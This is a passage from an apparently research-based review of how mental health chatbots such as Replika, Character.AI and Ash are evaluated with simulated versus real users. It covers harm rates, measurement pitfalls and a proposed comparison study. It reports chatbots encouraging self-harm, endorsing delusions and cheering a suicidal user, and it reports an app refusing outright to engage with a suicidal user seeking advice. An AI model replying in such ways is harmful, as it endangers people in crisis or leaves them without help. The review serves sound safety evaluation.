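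Nobody appears to have tested whether the ban made teenagers safer. Some may have lied about their age or moved to an app with weaker safeguards. Others may have been upset to lose a companion, as Replika users were when the company put features behind a paywall. Researchers could use Pew's autumn 2025 survey, in which 9 percent of teenagers had used Character.AI, as a baseline to measure how many left, but not to learn what happened to them.

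There is little evidence about Character.AI's other safeguards. Oberoi could not reproduce the encouragement of self-harm alleged in Kentucky's complaint, which is a mildly hopeful sign. But in Liao and colleagues' test, run after SB 243 took effect, three Character.AI characters were still in the most harmful group. That test simulated users in Singapore, so it can't show whether the company had improved its replies to Californians.

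Replika's history shows why a company should have to publish its protocol. The app automatically referred users to a crisis line in 2021, but apparently did not do so in Juneja and Lomidze's later test. An outsider had no easy way to tell whether Replika had removed the safeguard, broken it by accident or changed its trigger words.

No published study has compared Replika's replies before and after the new laws. The conversations that Hwang and colleagues collected would make a good baseline because they all took place before the end of October 2025, days before New York's law took effect. Replika rarely pointed users to outside help in those conversations, so a working crisis protocol should noticeably increase referrals if users disclose suicidal thoughts about as often as before.

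## How findings from simulated users compare with those from real users

Researchers have mostly asked different questions about simulated and real users, so few of their results are directly comparable. These are the main cases:

| Study | System | Users | What it measured | Conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and Lomidze | Companions: Replika and Character.AI (models not named) | Simulated | Share of replies that were harmful | Depression, anxiety, PTSD, eating disorders | About 14% on Replika, 36% on Character.AI |
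| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Nine general assistants, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Simulated, seeking a failure | Concern, scored 1 to 10 | Depression, psychosis, mania, OCD, insecure attachment | Worst for psychosis and mania |
| Mock and colleagues | 18 general assistants, including GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulated teenagers | Share of safety criteria failed | Suicide risk, self-harm, substance use, dependence | Missed indirect suicide risk about half the time |
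| Chu and colleagues | Replika, Character.AI and a test chatbot on GPT-4.1 | Real, donated chats | Type of reply | Distress in general | Replika asked questions, GPT-4.1 gave advice |
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT, many versions | Real, donated chats | Referral to professionals | Depression | Almost the same rate with and without symptoms |
| Moore and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT on GPT-4o | Real, already harmed | Replies to delusional, suicidal and violent messages | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | 9.9% encouraged or assisted self-harm after suicidal messages |
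| Stamatis and colleagues | Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot (September and December 2025) | Real, random sample | Missing crisis resources | Suicide and self-harm | 3 of 800 flagged sessions (0.38%) |

### Depression, suicidal thoughts and delusions

The two kinds of evidence agree most on how Replika treats distressed users, even though two different teams gathered them and used different scoring methods. Curiosity was the most common emotion in Replika's replies to simulated users, and in conversations donated by real users it usually answered distress with a question. It seldom mentioned outside help to either group. Chu and colleagues did not rate harm in the donated conversations, so these can't confirm the harm rate found with simulated users.

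Depression is probably much easier to recognise in a simulated user than in a real one. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT users with at least moderate symptoms used slightly more first-person pronouns (31 per 1,000 words, compared with 25 for other users) and slightly more absolute words. But given one user with such symptoms and one without, their best statistical model would correctly identify the one with symptoms only 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A persona written to be severely depressed, and steered back to the subject whenever it strays, gives a chatbot far more evidence of depression.

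Evidence from both simulated and real users suggests that chatbots are weakest when users only hint at suicidal thoughts. General assistants often missed hints from simulated teenagers, and in his last exchange with a Character.AI character, Sewell Setzer used a phrase that hid his meaning. The evidence on explicit statements is less consistent. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario labelled active suicidal ideation, but Reddit users have posted exchanges in which it cheerfully encouraged someone who planned to die. Those exchanges are from 2023 or earlier, so they don't contradict the newer test.

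GPT-4o and GPT-5 were among the nine models that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested with simulated users, and they also produced most of the chatbot messages in the harmed users' logs. Simulated users with psychosis drew some of the most concerning replies, and the chatbots in the logs often endorsed delusions. None of this evidence on delusions comes from a companion app. Chatbots also handled violence worse than suicide in both the logs and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' scripts, but the scripts came from reports of similar incidents, so the two findings are not fully independent.

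### PTSD, eating disorders and other gaps

Eating disorders had the highest harm rate on Replika, but there is almost no evidence from real users to check this against. Nobody appears to have rated companion chatbot conversations with people known to have an eating disorder, and the questionnaires Chu and colleagues used did not cover eating disorders. In its lawsuit against Character.AI, Kentucky alleges insults about weight rather than praise for restraint, which supports the general concern but not the specific finding.

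The evidence on PTSD is equally limited. The Replika result comes from two personas, and SIM-VAIL, the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, did not include PTSD. Reddit posts also show Replika responding uncritically to real users' substance use, but nobody knows which of those users had PTSD.

For OCD, the findings from simulated and real users differ mainly because of what was counted. Many posters on an OCD forum described using chatbots for compulsions, while simulated users with OCD drew the least concerning replies in SIM-VAIL. However, SIM-VAIL's overall score gave little weight to repeated reassurance.

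One new survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), goes beyond depression. It recruited people who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and who had also had recent suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient mental health care, or a diagnosed condition. It asked them why they turned to AI and what good or harm they thought it had done. Such a survey can include people with PTSD or an eating disorder, but it records their opinions of the replies, and someone with an eating disorder may have welcomed harmful praise for their dieting.

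Stamatis and colleagues say that extending an audit like Ash's to disordered eating, mania, delusions or substance use would require, for each one, new instructions for the LLM judge, an estimate of how common the problem is, and a separate check by clinicians.

### Why 14 percent, 0.38 percent and 9.9 percent can't be ranked

The percentages in the table don't support ranking the chatbots by safety, because the studies differ in whom they sampled, what they counted as a failure and which denominator they used. They don't show that Ash is about 37 times safer than Replika, or that the chatbots in the harmed users' logs fall between the two.

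Replika's users were simulated and mostly severely unwell, Ash's were ordinary customers, and the people in the logs had already come to harm.

Replika failed if it made a harmful statement, whereas Ash failed if it didn't provide crisis resources. The same reply could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

The failure rates are calculated per reply on Replika, per flagged session on Ash and per suicidal message in the logs. Even within the Ash audit, the rate depends on the denominator. The three failures are 3.75 percent of the 80 confirmed at-risk sessions but 0.015 percent of all 20,000 sessions.

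The rule for ending a simulated conversation can also change the measured rate of bad replies. In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user stopped once it judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. If a chatbot's third reply is its only bad one, the rate is one in three if the conversation ends there, but one in ten if it continues for seven more replies. SIM-VAIL's main scores are for whole conversations, but a per-reply rate calculated from such a test would be too high.

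### From high-risk conversations to all conversations

A harm rate among high-risk conversations becomes a rate among all conversations only with two more numbers: the share of conversations that are high-risk, and the harm rate in the rest. If *p* is the high-risk share, the overall rate is:

$$h_{\text{all}} = p\,h_{\text{high}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{other}}$$

The following numbers are invented. Two apps each have 100,000 conversations a week, and in both, one ordinary conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful reply.

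| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk conversations | 1,000 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Harm rate in high-risk conversations | 20% | 8% |
| Harmful high-risk conversations | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful ordinary conversations | 99 | 95 |
| All harmful conversations | 299 (0.3%) | 495 (0.5%) |

App B is much safer for a person in crisis, but its overall rate is worse because more of its users are in crisis. A regulator who compared only overall rates would penalize the company whose app is safer for people in crisis.

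The rate of harm in ordinary conversations matters too. If it were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, App A would have 990 harmful ordinary conversations and 200 harmful high-risk ones. Stress tests include almost no ordinary conversations. In the Replika test, the personas expressed a harmful belief in about 39 percent of their messages and a risky plan in about 12 percent, while two-thirds of the messages in donated chats contained no distress, request for help or sincere belief.

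Nobody outside Replika's maker knows what share of its conversations are high-risk, so this calculation isn't possible for Replika yet. The calculation would also assume that real users get the same replies as simulated users in the same situation.

### Simulated users talk more and complain less

The most direct test of that assumption covers general assistants. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took about 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas, including 62 conversations about mental health. A language model summarised what each user was trying to do, and seven simulated users then pursued the same goals with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 each played two of the simulated users, one prompted to be "a human user" and the other given a persona written for the task. The seventh was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages.

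The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six models prompted to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. Most of the models made fewer grammatical mistakes than the real users. The models also gave the chatbot much more positive feedback, expressed joy more often, and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

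Giving the models a detailed persona made one of these problems worse. The researchers scored how far each simulated user's pattern of personal disclosures was from the real one, where 0 would be a perfect match. GPT-5.2 scored 58 as a generic user and 92 with a persona, and the other two models also got worse. Models seem to bring up biographical details because they have just been given them. This is worrying for mental health tests, which depend on detailed personas.

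UserLM was closer to real users on most measures, with a disclosure score of 23. This may be partly because some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on. But it was the worst of the seven at matching how users' emotions vary from subject to subject, which is a serious weakness in a simulated patient.

The study measured how users behaved but not whether the chatbot's replies were safe, so the conclusion about flattering results is an inference, though a reasonable one. The real conversations were about getting a task done, and the researchers drew some of them from a collection with toxic material removed, which may have excluded some of the darkest disclosures. Someone confiding in a companion chatbot may well write more than 150 words.

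### Realistic patients at the wrong level of disclosure

Other researchers have asked clinicians whether simulated users in crisis seem real. The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians rated an early set of simulated users 4.1 out of 5 for realism on average. An even earlier version had been too direct and forthcoming. The team also doubted whether a model could capture the shame of someone seeking help.

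A larger check, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), produced less favorable results. In it, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played ten characters in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six Spring Health clinicians divided up the 90 conversations so that three rated each one. Their median rating was 4 out of 5 ("mostly realistic") for the characters as people with mental health concerns, but 3 ("somewhat realistic") for how the characters communicated. The clinicians' most common complaint was repetition.

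The doctors who found SIM-VAIL's simulated users convincing read single exchanges, so they could have missed a user saying the same thing six times in a conversation.

The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the level the researchers intended 71.6 percent of the time, and nearly all the other ratings were lower than intended. A chatbot that passes a supposedly high-risk case may therefore have been tested on a milder one.

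The simulation did much worse on disclosure, meaning how openly the characters talked about suicidal thoughts. Each character had instructions to show low, moderate or high disclosure, but the clinicians' ratings matched those instructions only 36.5 percent of the time, compared with about a third for picking a level at random. Clinicians rated characters as more open than instructed about as often as less open. Some of the mismatch may come from clinicians disagreeing about what counts as open. Still, these conversations can't show that a chatbot does well with guarded users, who are the hardest and most important case.

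The test has since grown to 100 characters. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that early simulated users thanked the chatbot profusely and wrote several polished paragraphs at a time. The team told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot seemed to have nothing more useful to offer, and many then quit in apparent frustration. The change is sensible, but nobody has checked whether real users in crisis quit at the same point or for the same reasons.

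Belli and colleagues also question what the realism ratings mean. Clinicians know how patients talk to therapists, but people are usually blunter with chatbots, so clinicians might rate a simulated user as realistic because it behaves like a patient in a therapist's office.

### Simulating how symptoms interact

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach, which tries to make simulated users realistic by modelling how their symptoms affect each other. Each user has a network of thoughts, feelings, bodily sensations, behaviours and outside events. For example, anxiety might lead a user to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and worsens the anxiety. Some of the links start out hidden, so the user doesn't mention them until the conversation touches on them. This could help simulate guarded users, whom VERA-MH's characters portrayed unreliably.

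The researchers built the networks from 516 published psychotherapy cases. They trained one model, the Observer, to draw a network from a description of a patient, and another, the Actor, to talk like someone with that network. After each practice conversation, the Observer drew a network from what the Actor had said. The researchers then trained the Actor to produce conversations for which this network more closely matched the original.

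Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile in their own area of expertise, then spent 15 minutes interviewing each of four simulators playing that patient. SimAI, one of the four, scored highest for authenticity, with an average of 4.60 out of 5. One participant praised a severely depressed simulated patient who gave exhausted answers such as "Numb" and "Not sure", very different from those of the chatty users Liu and colleagues describe. SimAI did worse than the best rival at staying in character (3.87 compared with 4.47) and at challenging the interviewer.

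Li and colleagues also used 42 simulated users to test how general assistants handle delusions in long conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, GPT-4o was the riskiest, and Gemini 3 Pro was in between. The failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such users themselves.

The match with the network is encouraging, but it shows only that the Actor follows the Observer's theory of the patient, which may be wrong. The source cases describe people in therapy, and the Actor practised with a simulated therapist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare SimAI with real people's behaviour over time.

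### Errors in both directions

A compliant simulated user can hide a chatbot's failures. If the user explains its history and states its feelings plainly, the chatbot doesn't have to notice a hint or ask a difficult question. If the user thanks the chatbot for a helpline number, the test doesn't show how the chatbot would respond to someone who says helplines are useless. In SAFE-Teen, the test by Mock and colleagues, some failures became more common when the teenager pushed back after a refusal.

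Tests with simulated users instructed to look for failures, like those in SIM-VAIL, are good for finding out what a chatbot can be led to say, but they overstate how often it says such things to real users.

A simulated user can make both errors at once, by pushing relentlessly for approval while describing its illness more clearly than a real patient would. The errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Replika's 14 percent rate of harmful replies is almost certainly higher than its rate in everyday use, because everyday conversations contain far more small talk. It is unknown whether the rate would be higher or lower for real people who make the same disclosures.

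Comparisons between products should be more reliable than the percentages, since every product is tested with the same simulated users. But the simulated users' long, tidy messages might help a weak model more than a strong one, which would make the gap between them look smaller.

### The programming interface and the app

Many simulations, including SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH, also differ from real use because they reach models through a programming interface, which bypasses the consumer app's filters and instructions. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between interface and app responses for general assistants in March 2026.

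They took the 30 questions about suicide that the Ash researchers had used and sent each one 100 times by each route to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, which produced 30,000 replies. A classifier recorded whether each reply directly answered the question, and it agreed with human raters on 96.3 percent of a sample.

| Questions | Direct answers through the programming interface | Direct answers in the app |
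|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |

A test through the programming interface would therefore greatly exaggerate how often most of these apps give dangerous information. The app was sometimes less cautious, though. Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often in its app (76.7 percent) than through the interface (71.0 percent). ChatGPT answered the riskiest questions in 35 of 600 attempts in its app but only one of 600 through the interface.

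The apps' extra caution also affected people asking for help. When a user with suicidal thoughts asked for advice, Grok's app never answered directly, but the same model always did through the interface. Some of the indirect replies may have pointed to a helpline, but Cantor and colleagues note that refusing to engage can also do harm.

These were single questions with no prior conversation, and none were put to a companion app. The Replika test avoided the problem because the personas used the app itself. For a small companion app built on somebody else's model, tests through the programming interface may be the better guide, because the app has only the safeguards its own developer adds.

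### A study that would link simulated and real users

No published study of a companion chatbot appears to have compared simulated and real users on the same disclosures, on the same version of the same app, with the same rubric. Researchers would need such a comparison to find out how well simulated users predict what happens to real ones.

A direct comparison could start with adult Replika users who agree to share their future conversations and fill in questionnaires about depression, anxiety, PTSD and eating disorders. For every disclosure, the researchers would record the message, the preceding conversation and the app version. Within days, before the app changes, they would give simulated users the same background and have them make a matching disclosure. They would instruct one simulated user to behave as the real person might and another to try to make the chatbot fail. Comparing the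 chatbot's responses to the two would show how much the instructions matter.

Clinicians would rate all the replies without knowing which users were real. They would record separately whether the chatbot endorsed something harmful, asked about the danger and pointed to help, so that including a helpline number couldn't make a bad reply look safe. The main result would be the share of disclosures the chatbot handled badly, for real and simulated users with each condition.

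The study would have to be large. If 10 percent of real disclosures and 15 percent of simulated ones drew a harmful reply, researchers would need roughly 680 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. About 1 percent of sessions on Ash involve suicide or self-harm risk, so finding 680 real disclosures of that kind would take about 68,000 sessions, which would be hard to collect without the company's help.

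The company would also have to copy each consenting user's stored notes and chat history into the simulated user's account. Otherwise the test would compare a chatbot that has, for example, two years of history with a user to one that has none. Researchers who read that someone is in danger have to offer help, which could change the rest of the conversation, so they could use only the chatbot's replies from before they intervened.

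Researchers could take a cheaper first step now by running VERA-MH's judge, which can score existing conversations as well as simulated ones, on the Replika and Character.AI chats that users have already donated, and having clinicians check a sample. The app versions and disclosures would not match those in any simulation, but conversations with real and simulated users would at least have scores on the same scale.
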